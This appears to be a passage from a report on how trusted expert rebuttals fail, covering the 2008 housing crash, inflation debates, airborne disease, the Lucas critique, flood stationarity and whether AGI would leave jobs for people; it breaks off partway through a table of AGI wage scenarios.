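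Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, reject the popular view that new kinds of mortgage caused the crisis. In 1981, regulators had approved loans that let borrowers pay less than the monthly interest. By 1990, about a third of the loans insured by Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored mortgage company, required little or no proof of income. War veterans had been buying houses with no deposit since the 1940s. Sudden jumps in payments did not cause most of the defaults either. Of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010, 84 per cent owed the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan.

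Foote and colleagues conclude that the expectation of rising prices led people to make risky loans, rather than the reverse. They have good evidence that these types of loan were decades old, but lenders made many more of them than before, and that could matter. When risky loans are rare, a local slump probably stays local. By 2005 lenders all over the country were relying on the same belief about prices, and this shared reliance could push most local markets down at once. People's trust in the rule had helped to weaken its premise, a problem related to the Lucas critique in economics.

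### What the investment banks expected

Investors knew what would happen to these loans if prices fell. In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated losses on a pool of subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit histories) under five scenarios. Foote and colleagues reproduce the figures.

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Losses on the loans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
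| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| (No name) | Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

Prices fell by about 30 per cent in three years, or about 11 per cent a year. The total fall was roughly twice that in the meltdown scenario. Lehman's analysts were badly wrong about house prices: they had no scenario in which prices fell that fast, though they had given a 15 per cent chance to prices rising at that rate. But they had understood the loans well. By 2012, forecasters expected losses of about 22 per cent on similar loans, which fits the relationship between prices and losses in the table.

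Weighting the losses by their probabilities gives an expected loss of 6 per cent. If the analysts had given the meltdown a 50 per cent probability and scaled down the other probabilities to match, the expected loss would have been about 11 per cent. So two investors who agreed on every loss in the table could still reach different decisions about whether to buy.

The 5 per cent for a meltdown matches what Laplace's rule gives after 60 quiet years, though Lehman's analysts may have reached it some other way. It would be a reasonable figure if the record were the only evidence, but house prices had also become unusually high relative to rents. A year's rent was usually between 5 and 5.5 per cent of a house's price from 1960 to 1995, and by 2006 it had dropped to 3.5 per cent. The hedge fund manager John Paulson and his colleague Paolo Pellegrini, who had never traded mortgages before, noticed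 that prices had outgrown inflation by 1.4 per cent a year from 1975 to 2000 and by over 7 per cent a year since. They calculated that prices would have to fall by almost 40 per cent to return to the old trend, bet on a fall, and made $15 billion.

Gerardi and colleagues reply that the pair's reasoning would have failed an undergraduate finance exam. Under standard theory, prices need not return to a trend, and if a fall were easy to predict, investors would already have sold. They conclude that the optimists were mistaken but not unreasonable, because the research available at the time was inconclusive. This is a fair defence of economists who declined to predict a crash, but a poor one of Lehman's probabilities, since someone who thinks prices are unpredictable should put the chance of a fall above 5 per cent.

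### Two ways of rating the same loans

Some analysts inside the banks reasoned from past data and others from how losses would arise, and they reached very different results. Banks pooled thousands of subprime loans and sold claims on them in layers. The bottom layers took the first losses, which protected investors in the top layer, rated AAA. If the layers beneath them made up 20 per cent of the pool and lenders recovered half of each bad loan, those investors lost nothing until 40 per cent of borrowers had lost their homes. The analysts who assessed these layers modelled individual borrowers, so they could work out what a national fall in house prices would do even though their data contained none, and the banks made the protective layers thick.

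The banks then pooled 90 to 100 of the lower layers into new securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which had AAA layers of their own. CDO analysts used past market data instead of modelling borrowers. In that data, the lower layers had never failed in large numbers at the same time, and the analysts assumed that this would continue.

That assumption greatly affected the estimated risk. A hypothetical CDO is made of 100 lower layers, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing, and its top investors lose money only if more than 20 fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that those investors lose money is about 1 in 50 million. If all 100 layers fail together whenever house prices fall, it is 1 in 20.

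Investors lost money on fewer than 10 per cent of the AAA securities that banks built directly from mortgage loans in 2006, but on about 90 per cent of the AAA layers of that year's CDOs. Mortgage analysts and CDO analysts often worked for the same bank. Mortgage analysts at UBS published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the lower layers of mortgage securities, while UBS was creating CDOs from such layers and investing heavily in those CDOs.

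### Who noticed, and how long it took

The economist Dean Baker warned of a housing bubble in 2002 because prices had risen much faster than rents. Prices kept rising for four more years, and Gerardi and colleagues say that early pessimists lost much of their credibility. Others were right about the bubble for doubtful reasons. Paul Krugman argued in his New York Times column in August 2005 that bubbles formed on the crowded coasts, where building is difficult, but some of the largest price swings turned out to be in Phoenix and Las Vegas, which have plenty of land. CEPR's *Do bubbles bother Bernanke?* (2005) gave better reasons that November, listing the gap between prices and rents, a jump in building and a drop in saving as signs of a bubble.

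The Fed also heard warnings from its own officials. At the June 2005 meeting, Jack Guynn, president of the Atlanta Fed, called price rises in parts of Florida "clearly, in my view, unsustainable" (Calculated Risk, *The FOMC Debates the Housing Bubble in 2005*, 2011). But optimists could accept that a few cities were overheated and still deny a national bubble. William Poole, who attended that year's meetings as president of the St. Louis Fed, later called their confidence that prices could not fall nationally "a significant mistake" (Naked Capitalism, *Greenspan Put, aka “Be Nice to Banks”, Trumped Recognition of Housing Bubble*, 2011).

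In February 2006 Bernanke, by then the Fed's chairman, still expected prices to keep rising, but more slowly, according to Wrightson's *Bernanke, Ben* (2006). By November the median price had dropped 3.5 per cent, and The Washington Times (2006) reported him saying that the correction might be worse than seemed likely. Analysts at the bank JPMorgan repeatedly suggested that the fall was ending. They titled one report "Continuing declines with stronger stabilization signs" in January 2007 and another "Near bottom" that September, but their November report began with the word "UGLY!"

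Policymakers took longer to see how falling house prices would affect the rest of the economy, because they had a second rebuttal to that concern. In 2005 Alan Greenspan, Bernanke's predecessor, said that price falls would probably not do substantial damage to the wider economy. One reason he gave, in remarks printed in the Journal of Accountancy, was that banks now sold their mortgages to investors, which spread the risk. Once prices were falling nationally, the same practice meant that nobody knew where the losses were.

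In *Seeing Like the Fed*, Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) studied transcripts of the Fed's policy meetings and found that officials tended to interpret uncomfortable facts favourably. They thought in terms of macroeconomics, which made it hard for them to connect foreclosures with mortgage securities and both with the wider economy. An earlier working paper, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, used software to sort the topics of meetings from 2000 to 2008. It found that officials discussed each part of the problem separately, and that even after Lehman collapsed in September 2008 they showed little awareness that a meltdown was under way.

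In hindsight, it is easy to pick out remarks that should have caused alarm, and officials who treat odd facts as harmless are usually right. But other evidence also suggests that the Fed paid little attention to this kind of danger. In an article on the economics website VoxEU, Golub, Kaya and Reay reported that only 12 of the 14,253 Fed documents they searched from 1998 to 2008 mentioned Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose near-collapse in 1998 had threatened the financial system.

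### A decade of false alarms about inflation

In November 2010, a group of 23 economists, investors and commentators published an open letter to Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve. They warned that the Fed's plan to create money to buy $600 billion of government bonds risked "currency debasement and inflation". Consumer prices rose by less than 2 per cent a year on average over the following decade. Bloomberg contacted the signatories in 2014, and those who answered stood by the letter. One of them, the historian Niall Ferguson, pointed out that they had warned of a risk and had not given a date. Nobody could prove the warning wrong without a date, but each year of low inflation made people less willing to listen to the next warning.

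Economists who dismissed the letter had a good causal argument as well as a growing track record. Almost 10 per cent of American workers were unemployed, so extra spending would mostly put idle people and factories to work before it raised prices. Banks also left most of the new money in their accounts at the Fed. The economists' rebuttal assumed that the economy had plenty of spare capacity.

In early 2021 Congress was considering a $1.9 trillion pandemic relief plan, only weeks after passing one of about $900 billion. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary who had helped design the 2009 stimulus, checked the premise in the Washington Post that February. He compared the extra spending each month with the output gap, the difference between what the economy was producing and what it could produce at normal capacity. The 2009 stimulus had filled about half the gap. Spending under the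 new plan would be about $150 billion a month, while the gap was about $50 billion a month and expected to shrink to $20 billion by the end of the year. Summers warned that this might cause "inflationary pressures of a kind we have not seen in a generation".

In March he gave equal chances to rising inflation, a recession brought on by the Fed's efforts to prevent it, and rapid growth without inflation.

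That February Jerome Powell, now the Fed chair, told senators that inflation dynamics change over time but "don't change on a dime". In terms of Bayes's rule, he was claiming a low transition probability. Krugman was also relaxed about inflation, because he expected households to save much of the money and state governments to spend their share slowly, and because even very low unemployment had hardly raised inflation in recent decades.

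Annual consumer price inflation reached 5 per cent in May 2021. Powell stopped calling it "transitory" at the end of November, and the Fed first raised interest rates in March 2022. Inflation peaked at 9.1 per cent in June 2022, the highest rate in about 40 years.

The following month, Krugman published a column called *I Was Wrong About Inflation*. He wrote that standard economic models had worked well after the 2008 crisis, so he had felt comfortable applying them in 2021, but that he should have realised extrapolating was unsafe in the new conditions created by Covid. He trusted the models because he had been right about inflation throughout the previous decade.

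### How wrong the rebuttal was

Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, tried to separate the causes in *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023). Blanchard had shared Summers's fear that the relief plan would overheat the labour market. In their model, wages depend on past and expected inflation and on the number of vacancies per unemployed worker. Prices depend on wages, energy and food costs, and shortages, which they measured by the frequency of Google searches for "shortage".

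They found that most of the initial surge came from energy prices, food prices and shortages. Tight labour markets contributed little at first, though their effect was growing and would probably last longer. So inflation did rise as Summers and Blanchard had feared, but at first mostly for other reasons.

The best defence of the people who dismissed the warnings is that the euro area had a smaller stimulus, yet its inflation peaked higher than America's, at 10.6 per cent, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up the price of gas. American inflation also came down more easily than Summers expected. In June 2022 he said that bringing it down would take about five years of unemployment above 5 per cent, or one year at 10 per cent. A year later inflation was 3 per cent and unemployment was 3.6 per cent.

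The defence has limits because supply and demand are hard to separate. Households with extra money bought more cars and furniture, which worsened shortages. Bernanke and Blanchard acknowledged that some of what their model counts as a supply problem may have started with demand. Adam Shapiro, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, sorted goods and services by whether their prices and quantities moved in the same direction. In 2022 he attributed about half of the excess inflation to supply and about a third to demand.

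The old rebuttal had worked in an economy with a lot of spare capacity. Summers had shown, using official estimates, that the relief plan was much larger than the capacity that remained, so people who kept using the rebuttal in 2021 were at least stretching it to a case it had never covered. They could say that they were unlucky, since the shocks to energy and food look like rare exceptions. But they would have done better to drop the rebuttal and, as Summers did in March, give a substantial chance to both high inflation and a mild outcome.

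### How often do trusted rebuttals fail?

Malthus, Rutherford, house prices and inflation are in this report because a trusted rebuttal failed in each case. We could have found four such failures whether these rebuttals fail one time in ten or one in ten thousand. The cases show that very able people with good data can get a rebuttal wrong, but they are no evidence that this happens often. They therefore don't show that the rebuttals to AI risk are probably wrong.

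To estimate how often rebuttals fail, a researcher would have to list the warnings before knowing how they turned out, and then count the failures. The result would still depend on what counts as one case. The inflation rebuttal would be right ten times and wrong twice if scored once a year from 2011 to 2022, but it would be a single failure if the whole episode counted as one case.

Hindsight also affects which people we remember for raising the alarm. Paulson is famous because he bet against subprime mortgages in 2006, and few people remember investors who bet against housing in 2002 and ran out of money. These cases also don't divide economists neatly into those who notice change and those who don't. Krugman was right about house prices in 2005 and about inflation in 2010, but wrong about inflation in 2021. Bernanke was wrong about house prices but right to dismiss the 2010 letter.

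Comparisons within a single case, such as the one between the mortgage analysts and the CDO analysts, can still show how a failure happened. But if prices had kept rising, nobody could have told from the results which method was better.

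## Why expert communities are slow to drop a rebuttal, and how some have repaired their methods

Physicists dropped the moonshine rebuttal within months of the discovery of fission. Other expert communities have kept a rule for decades after evidence began to contradict it, partly because of how they promote, blame and teach their members.

### The island of volcano watchers

Alexander's parable about the volcano, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year, is about who gets promoted. The queen of the island employs vulcanologists to warn her. Some are honest and study the colour of the lava and the smell of the sulphur. The others belong to a secret cult and consult a rock on which someone has written that the volcano is not erupting. The queen punishes honest vulcanologists when they raise false alarms, and is annoyed when they admit that they aren't sure. The cultists are always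 confident and almost always right, so she promotes them. After 500 years all the royal advisers are cultists. When the lava looks odd, the sulphur smells different and the earth shakes, they say that everything is fine, and the eruption kills everyone.

This doesn't take much bad luck. At those odds, a cultist has about a 96 per cent chance of getting through a 40-year career without an eruption, and the chance of 500 quiet years is about 61 per cent. Honest advisers can also disappear quickly. Suppose half the advisers start out honest, the queen dismisses 2 per cent of the honest ones each year for false alarms, and new recruits are honest in the same proportion as the advisers who remain. After a century, only about 12 per cent are honest. The queen counts mistakes without weighing how serious they are, although a false alarm wastes an evacuation and a missed eruption destroys the island.

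The cultists also make the queen too confident. Alexander imagines somebody who is 99.9 per cent sure that a disaster won't happen, hears several experts agree, and becomes 99.999 per cent sure. That is a hundredfold increase in the odds. Two honest advisers could justify it if they worked independently, never raised false alarms and missed only one eruption in ten. Each would then be ten times as likely to say "no eruption" in a safe year as before an eruption, so together they would multiply the odds by a hundred. Cultists say "no eruption" whatever the volcano is doing, so even a hundred of them add no evidence, and the queen should have stayed at 99.9 per cent.

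Experts seldom ignore the evidence altogether, but they often learned from the same textbooks and rely on the same few studies. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts would be.

### Blame and teaching

Alexander suggests that experts also stick to a well-known rule because it is more humiliating to fail by departing from it than to miss something that everyone else missed too. Suppose an economist thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a crash is coming. If she keeps quiet and it comes, her colleagues will have missed it too, whereas if she warns people and it doesn't come, she will be wrong alone. A warning has a four-in-five chance of damaging her reputation, so she gains from giving it only if being right would help her more than four times as much as being wrong would hurt her. The public might well want to hear about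 a one-in-five chance of a crash, though. Even being right may not help her if the crash takes too long to come, as the early pessimists about American house prices found.

Teachers can pass on a rule without the reason for it. Economists' aversion to talk of full automation may spread this way. A student can learn that machines do not cause lasting mass unemployment, and pass the exam, without ever hearing that the argument holds only if machines leave some work for people. Some of those students become lecturers and teach the rule the same way.

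### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They used a program that groups papers by wording and subject keywords to find the 3,076 small subfields in which these researchers had worked, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading figures were still alive.

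After a star's death, the star's former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. The increase was largest, at about 38 per cent, among papers that ended up in the top 1 per cent by citations, and there was no clear increase among papers that few people cited. Most of the extra papers came from scientists new to the subfield rather than from the star's established rivals.

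The stars had not kept these people out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award grants from the National Institutes of Health, America's main funder of medical research, and only three edited journals. Newcomers seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous person. Publications by outsiders rose by about 13 per cent after the death of a star with more citations than the median, and by a statistically insignificant 4 per cent after the death of a less-cited star. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

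This is good evidence that prominent people discourage newcomers, but weaker evidence that fields cling to false beliefs. The newcomers mostly added ideas and did not overturn what the subfield already believed. Azoulay and colleagues also point out that earlier studies found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept a revolutionary theory. A field is probably most at risk of keeping a rule that is slightly wrong or out of date when no discovery as dramatic as fission exposes the error.

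### Why doctors denied that COVID-19 was airborne

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared that COVID-19 was not airborne, except during certain medical procedures, and called it "misinformation" to say otherwise. It thought the virus travelled on contaminated surfaces and in large droplets that soon fall to the ground. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, trace this view to a reaction against a much older mistake.

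For most of history, doctors believed that bad air, or miasma, caused disease, and that belief was also hard to shift. When the doctor John Snow traced cholera to a London water pump in 1854, the Board of Health saw "no reason to adopt this belief", and he died before officials accepted his finding. By 1900 researchers had shown that cholera, childbed fever and malaria all spread in other ways.

In 1910 the American health official Charles Chapin went further and argued that hardly any common disease spread through the air. His practical motive was to get people to avoid close contact with the sick. He wrote that he knew "from experience" that they would not learn to do so as long as they thought the air was the main danger. He knew germs could travel a long way. A few years earlier a microbiologist had gargled with harmless bacteria and recited Shakespeare in the empty House of Commons,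 and colonies grew on dishes more than 21 metres away. But Chapin thought large droplets better explained why people mostly catch diseases from those close to them.

Aerosols, the tiny particles that float in the air, are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out. Infection should therefore be easiest at close range under both theories, so observing this favours neither, just as Russell's chicken could not learn the farmer's plans from being fed. Researchers still treated it as proof that droplets spread infection. During the Second World War, for example, American military doctors found that soldiers in less crowded barracks fell ill less often, and concluded that droplets were the cause.

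Anyone who thought a disease was airborne had to meet a much higher standard. To prove that tuberculosis was airborne, researchers piped air from a hospital ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years. About three animals a month caught the disease, while none did in a second group whose air had passed under ultraviolet light. The results were published in 1962. Most doctors did not accept that measles and chickenpox were airborne until the 1980s, after outbreaks in which people caught them without sharing a room with the person who infected them.

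The WHO began recommending ventilation in November 2020, acknowledged aerosol transmission in April 2021 and put the word "airborne" on one of its web pages in December 2021. Meanwhile, people spent much time and money disinfecting surfaces and putting up plastic screens, which do little against an airborne virus.

The rule had been wrong about measles and chickenpox all along, so this was not a regime change. The virus was new, but breath behaved as it always had. Chapin had applied a sound argument about diseases such as cholera to diseases it never fitted. Doctors could not have found the mistake in the rule's long record, because they had used the rule itself to decide how each disease spread.

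Jimenez and several of his co-authors argued publicly in 2020 that the virus was airborne, so they are not neutral historians. They accept that the delay had other causes, such as the cost of better masks and ventilation. But those causes cannot explain why doctors resisted the idea that measles was airborne decades earlier.

### The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

Economists had to repair their methods after a rule broke down in the 1970s. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips showed that British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Others built this relationship, the Phillips curve, into their forecasting models, and many concluded that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But in 1975 inflation and unemployment in America both averaged more than 8 per cent.

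Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, explained why the curve could look reliable and still be useless as a guide to policy. In his model, a business can see the price of its own product but not the general level of prices. When its own price rises more than expected, it assumes that demand for its product has probably gone up, and produces more. It has no reason to do so if it expected all prices to rise. In simplified form,

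output above normal (%) = b × (actual inflation − expected inflation),

where b measures how strongly businesses respond.

Suppose b is one half and people expect inflation of 2 per cent. Output is 1 per cent above normal in a year of 4 per cent inflation, and 1 per cent below normal in a year without any. An economist who plots many such years will find a dependable trade-off between inflation and output. If the government relies on that trade-off and aims for 4 per cent inflation every year, people will come to expect it. This shifts the curve, so that 4 per cent inflation brings only normal output and 2 per cent leaves output 1 per cent below normal. If the government also makes inflation more erratic, b itself will fall, because businesses learn that a rise in their own price usually reflects general inflation rather than stronger demand for their product.

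Lucas accepted that the big economic models were good at forecasting the next few quarters. He attributed part of this to forecasters' habit of correcting for recent errors, such as lowering their next predictions when the latest ones had been too high. This is a sensible way to follow a relationship that drifts, but its success doesn't show what would happen under a different policy. A stock rebuttal's good recent record has the same weakness, since it was set under the old conditions.

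Lucas's remedy was to start from what a new policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the technology of production, and work out how their decisions would change. For example, earlier economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit by assuming firms expected it to be permanent. Lucas considered a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one. Firms rush to invest while they can, and by his rough calculation the effect is about 4.5 times as large.

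The remedy works only when people understand the policy. Lucas thought nobody could reliably predict the effects of improvised measures, because nobody could know what people would expect next. Many Keynesian economists also doubted that his critique explained much of what went wrong in the 1970s. A repair can also become a formality. In 1996 the economist Stanley Fischer observed that his colleagues routinely acknowledged the Lucas critique, then said it did not apply to their work or that they had already dealt with it. In 2021 Krugman still relied partly on the recent behaviour of the Phillips curve when he played down the risk of inflation.

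### Is stationarity dead?

Water engineers have argued about whether such a repair can do more harm than good. They traditionally assume stationarity, meaning that the chance of a flood of a given size is the same every year, so they can use old records to decide how high to build a levee. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) wrote that this idea "permeates training and practice" and that climate change had made it unfit to be the default assumption. The world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, much of which has to last for decades. According to a summary of the paper, planners knew about climate change but had been slow to change how they worked.

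The assumption makes a large difference over the life of a structure. A levee that fails only in a once-in-a-century flood has about a 39 per cent chance of failing at least once in 50 years. If such floods become twice as frequent, the chance rises to about 64 per cent.

But engineers who give up stationarity need another model to replace it. In *Stationarity is undead*, Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) re-examined three published studies that had modelled changing flood risk on American rivers, and calculated how uncertain their results were. Such a model can help when engineers know what is driving the change. When they merely fit a trend to the record, they may pick the wrong kind of trend, and this extra uncertainty can cancel out any improvement. If 30 years of data suggest that floods have grown by 10 per cent, give or take 10 percentage points, extending that trend for another 60 years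 gives further growth of anywhere from zero to 40 per cent. In such cases, Serinaldi and Kilsby recommend keeping the stationary model and stating its uncertainty openly. This resembles Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument for using simple rules when data are scarce.

*Risks from dismissing stationarity* adds that much longer records show local trends almost everywhere, but these trends tend to reverse, so an engineer with 30 years of data may have recorded only the rising part of a river's trend. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal*, give an example of a change that does belong in a model. If engineers know how much of a river's catchment has become urban, and when, they should use that information because it reduces their uncertainty.

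The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Milly and colleagues objected to assuming stationarity without checking, while Serinaldi and Kilsby objected to assuming change without knowing its cause. A model of change suits extreme rainfall fairly well because the main driver is well understood. Warmer air can hold about 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which publishes the rainfall estimates that American engineers use to design drains, is dropping the assumption of stationarity in its new edition, Atlas 15, and adopting a nonstationary one. It scheduled publication for 2026 in the 48 contiguous states and 2027 elsewhere, nearly two decades after Milly and colleagues published their objection.

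### A working check

Lucas and the hydrologists both looked for what a rule depended on. Anyone can check a stock rebuttal in a similar way, by writing down its premise, deciding what would show that the premise was failing, and watching for that instead of counting the rebuttal's successes. The table applies this check to earlier cases.

| Rebuttal | Premise | What to watch |
| --- | --- | --- |
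| House prices do not fall nationwide | Nothing will push most local markets down together | How many lenders across the country rely on rising prices |
| Extra government spending will not cause high inflation | The economy has plenty of spare capacity | The size of the spending compared with the output gap |
| Atomic power is moonshine | Every reaction needs its own supply of energy | Any reaction that releases spare neutrons |
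| Common diseases do not spread through the air | Only large droplets carry enough germs to infect people | Infections between people who were never close together |

A useful sign that a premise has failed must be more probable if the premise has failed than if it still holds. Even a weak sign can be useful if it arrives often. In the earlier Bayesian example, one failure of a rebuttal was 50 times as probable under the new conditions as under the old. If a bad result on a yearly measurement is only three times as probable under the new conditions, four bad years in a row still provide more evidence than that one failure (3⁴ = 81), as long as each year's result is independent of the others. When the rebuttal itself is tested only once a decade, the yearly measurement will usually show sooner whether the premise still holds.

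The table is easy to fill in after the event, but beforehand people may pick the wrong premise, or one so vague that nothing could count against it. It therefore helps to commit publicly to a sign in advance, and to let critics propose signs too. Even a good sign may be a poor guide to timing. Physicists found the spare neutrons more than three years before the first reactor ran, which was useful notice, but American house prices looked too high compared with rents for several years before they fell.

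The queen could have used the check without knowing anything about volcanoes, just by asking each adviser what he would expect to see before an eruption. An honest vulcanologist would have told her about the lava and the sulphur, but a cultist could have based his answer only on the rock.

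## "Machines have always created new jobs"

Economists usually respond to the worry that machines will put everyone out of work by calling it an example of the lump-of-labour fallacy. The fallacy is to assume that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that anything a machine does leaves less for people. The economist David Schloss coined the phrase in 1891 to describe workmen who held back their output because they feared using up the available work.

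The amount of work is not fixed, because people spend or invest the money a machine saves. Suppose a machine halves the cost of making shoes. Either customers pay less for shoes and can spend more on other things, or the shoe company makes bigger profits, which its owners spend or invest. Somebody has to produce what they buy, and the shoemakers who lost their jobs can help produce it. This may take years, and many shoemakers may end up with worse jobs, but the total number of jobs need not fall.

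### Two centuries of alarms

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, at first believed that machinery benefited everyone. In 1821 he changed his mind and added a chapter to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, in which he wrote that workers' fear of machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error". He imagined a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on supporting workers. One year, half of them build a machine while the other half produce £7,500 worth of food and other necessities. The capitalist takes his usual profit of £2,000, which leaves £5,500 to support workers the next year. He is as rich as before, because he now owns a machine worth £7,500, but he can support fewer than half as many workers. Ricardo thought that in practice machines would arrive gradually and that capitalists would save more and hire again. His example therefore shows that machines can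 hurt workers as a class for a time, but it doesn't show that the harm is permanent.

In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment" but called it a temporary phase. He expected living standards in advanced countries to rise four- to eightfold within a century, after which people would work about 15 hours a week. He was roughly right about living standards, but people mostly chose to buy more instead of working less. The average workweek in America's private sector was still 34.4 hours in November 2026, according to official figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

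The next big alarm came in America in the early 1960s. Unemployment was close to 7 per cent in 1961, and many people blamed automation. In 1964 a group of scientists, economists and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, warning that computers and automatic machines would need "progressively less human labor". They proposed a guaranteed income for everyone. A government commission replied in 1966 that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and blamed the joblessness mostly on weak demand. By then unemployment had fallen below 4 per cent.

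About 69 million Americans had jobs in 1964, and more than 160 million do now. The share of adults with jobs has risen from about 56 per cent to 59.3 per cent, mainly because far more women took paid work. The share of men with jobs fell considerably, partly because more of them are retired or studying, so the record is not as good as the slogan suggests. Still, computers spread through offices over the same period without any visible effect on the totals.

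In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that machines might replace workers as they had replaced horses. For most of the nineteenth century, new machines increased the demand for horses, because railways needed them to carry goods to and from the stations. A horse breeder in 1900 could truthfully have said that machines had always created more work for horses. Lorries and tractors then took over that work, and the number of horses and mules in America fell from about 26 million during the First World War to about 3 million by 1960.

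Unlike horses, people can own property, vote and learn new jobs. Property and votes can protect people's incomes, but they do not by themselves give employers a reason to hire those people. Learning a new job helps only if there is one that a machine cannot do more cheaply.

### The rebuttal today

In May 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published a confident version of the rebuttal, *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*. The firm invests in AI companies and so has an interest in calming people down, but its examples are good. Roughly a third of American workers were in farming in the early twentieth century, compared with about 2 per cent in 2017, and their descendants found work in factories, hospitals and software companies. Spreadsheets eliminated about a million bookkeeping jobs, while the number of financial analysts grew by about 1.5 million. Travel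 agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, but the remaining workers' pay has risen from 87 to 99 per cent of the average wage.

The firm argues that AI could cause a jobs apocalypse only if human wants suddenly stopped growing. This is a good reply to the belief that there is a limited amount of work to do, but someone can fear full automation without believing that. Even if the demand for legal advice were endless, lawyers could still have no work if machines gave better advice for less money.

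In *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?*, Rob Atkinson (2025) of the Washington think tank ITIF responds to this objection. He sees no reason to think that AGI will arrive soon, if ever, and argues that even much better AI would leave massive amounts of work for people. For example, a self-driving school bus would still need an adult to watch the children, and robots won't be arresting criminals. He also doubts that employers would keep all the savings from AI, because competition forces them to cut prices and raise wages.

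Atkinson's defence is more to the point than a16z's, but it depends on a forecast about AI and robots rather than on economics. Some of the jobs he lists, such as plumber and stonemason, may last only until someone builds a good enough robot. Others, such as priest and legislator, may last because people want a human to do them, whatever machines can do.

The rebuttal's premise is that people keep some tasks that machines cannot do, or cannot do more cheaply, and that these tasks can provide a job at a living wage to everyone who wants one. Shulman and Byrnes argue that AGI would not leave enough such tasks.

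### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some economists reply that people would still have useful work even if machines were better at everything. They rely on comparative advantage, which Ricardo made famous in 1817 as an argument for trade between countries.

Suppose a machine can make 20 units of product A or 10 units of product B in an hour, and a person can make one unit of either. The machine is faster at both, but it gives up two As for each B it makes, whereas a person gives up only one. So the person should make B. If ten people spend an hour making B, they free a machine for an hour to make 20 As, while the ten people could have made only 10.

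The principle shows that the person has something useful to do, but not that the work pays enough to live on. Nobody will pay more for a B made by a person than for an identical one made by a machine. The machine makes ten an hour, so each costs a tenth of the machine's hourly rent. The person makes one an hour, so they can earn at most a tenth of that rent per hour.

| Machine's rent per hour | Cost of one A | Cost of one B | Most a person can earn per hour |
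| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 (machines are scarce) | $25 | $50 | $50 |
| $2 (machines are plentiful) | $0.10 | $0.20 | $0.20 |

The person's skill is the same in both rows, and so is the machine's. The pay differs by a factor of 250 because machines have become cheaper to use.

Whether a person can live on $0.20 an hour depends on prices. In both rows an hour's pay buys one B or two As, which is no less than the person could make alone. If A and B were all people needed, the person would be no poorer than in a world without machines. But people also need food and housing, which take land and energy. Machines may not make these cheaper, and could make them more expensive, because data centres and robot factories use land and energy too. If food and housing cost $10 a day, a person earning $0.20 an hour would have to work 50 hours to pay for one day. Something like this happened to the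 horses, which could still pull a plough in 1960 but whose ploughing was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

### Two models of the transition to AGI

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as machines approach the ability to do everything. It divides all work into small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. In the model, machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computation, and that threshold rises over time. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one is not much use without doing more of the rest.

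In this model, automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that still need people, but it also pushes wages down by leaving people to compete for fewer of those tasks. The net effect depends on how fast automation advances relative to the building of new machines.

In the simplest version, a machine does as much work per hour as a person on any task it can do. Suppose the economy has enough machines to do three times as much work as its people. An hour of human work pays more than an hour of machine work until machines can do three quarters of the tasks. Beyond that point, some people have to compete with machines at the same tasks, so all human work pays only as much as machine work, even though almost a quarter of tasks may still need a person. If companies build enough machines to do nine times as much work as people, the threshold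 rises to nine tenths of tasks. More machines help workers here because they make human work scarcer relative to machine work.

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | More tasks every year, but never all of them | They rise indefinitely, at about the pace of the past century |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They collapse as full automation approaches |
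| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | They collapse sooner |
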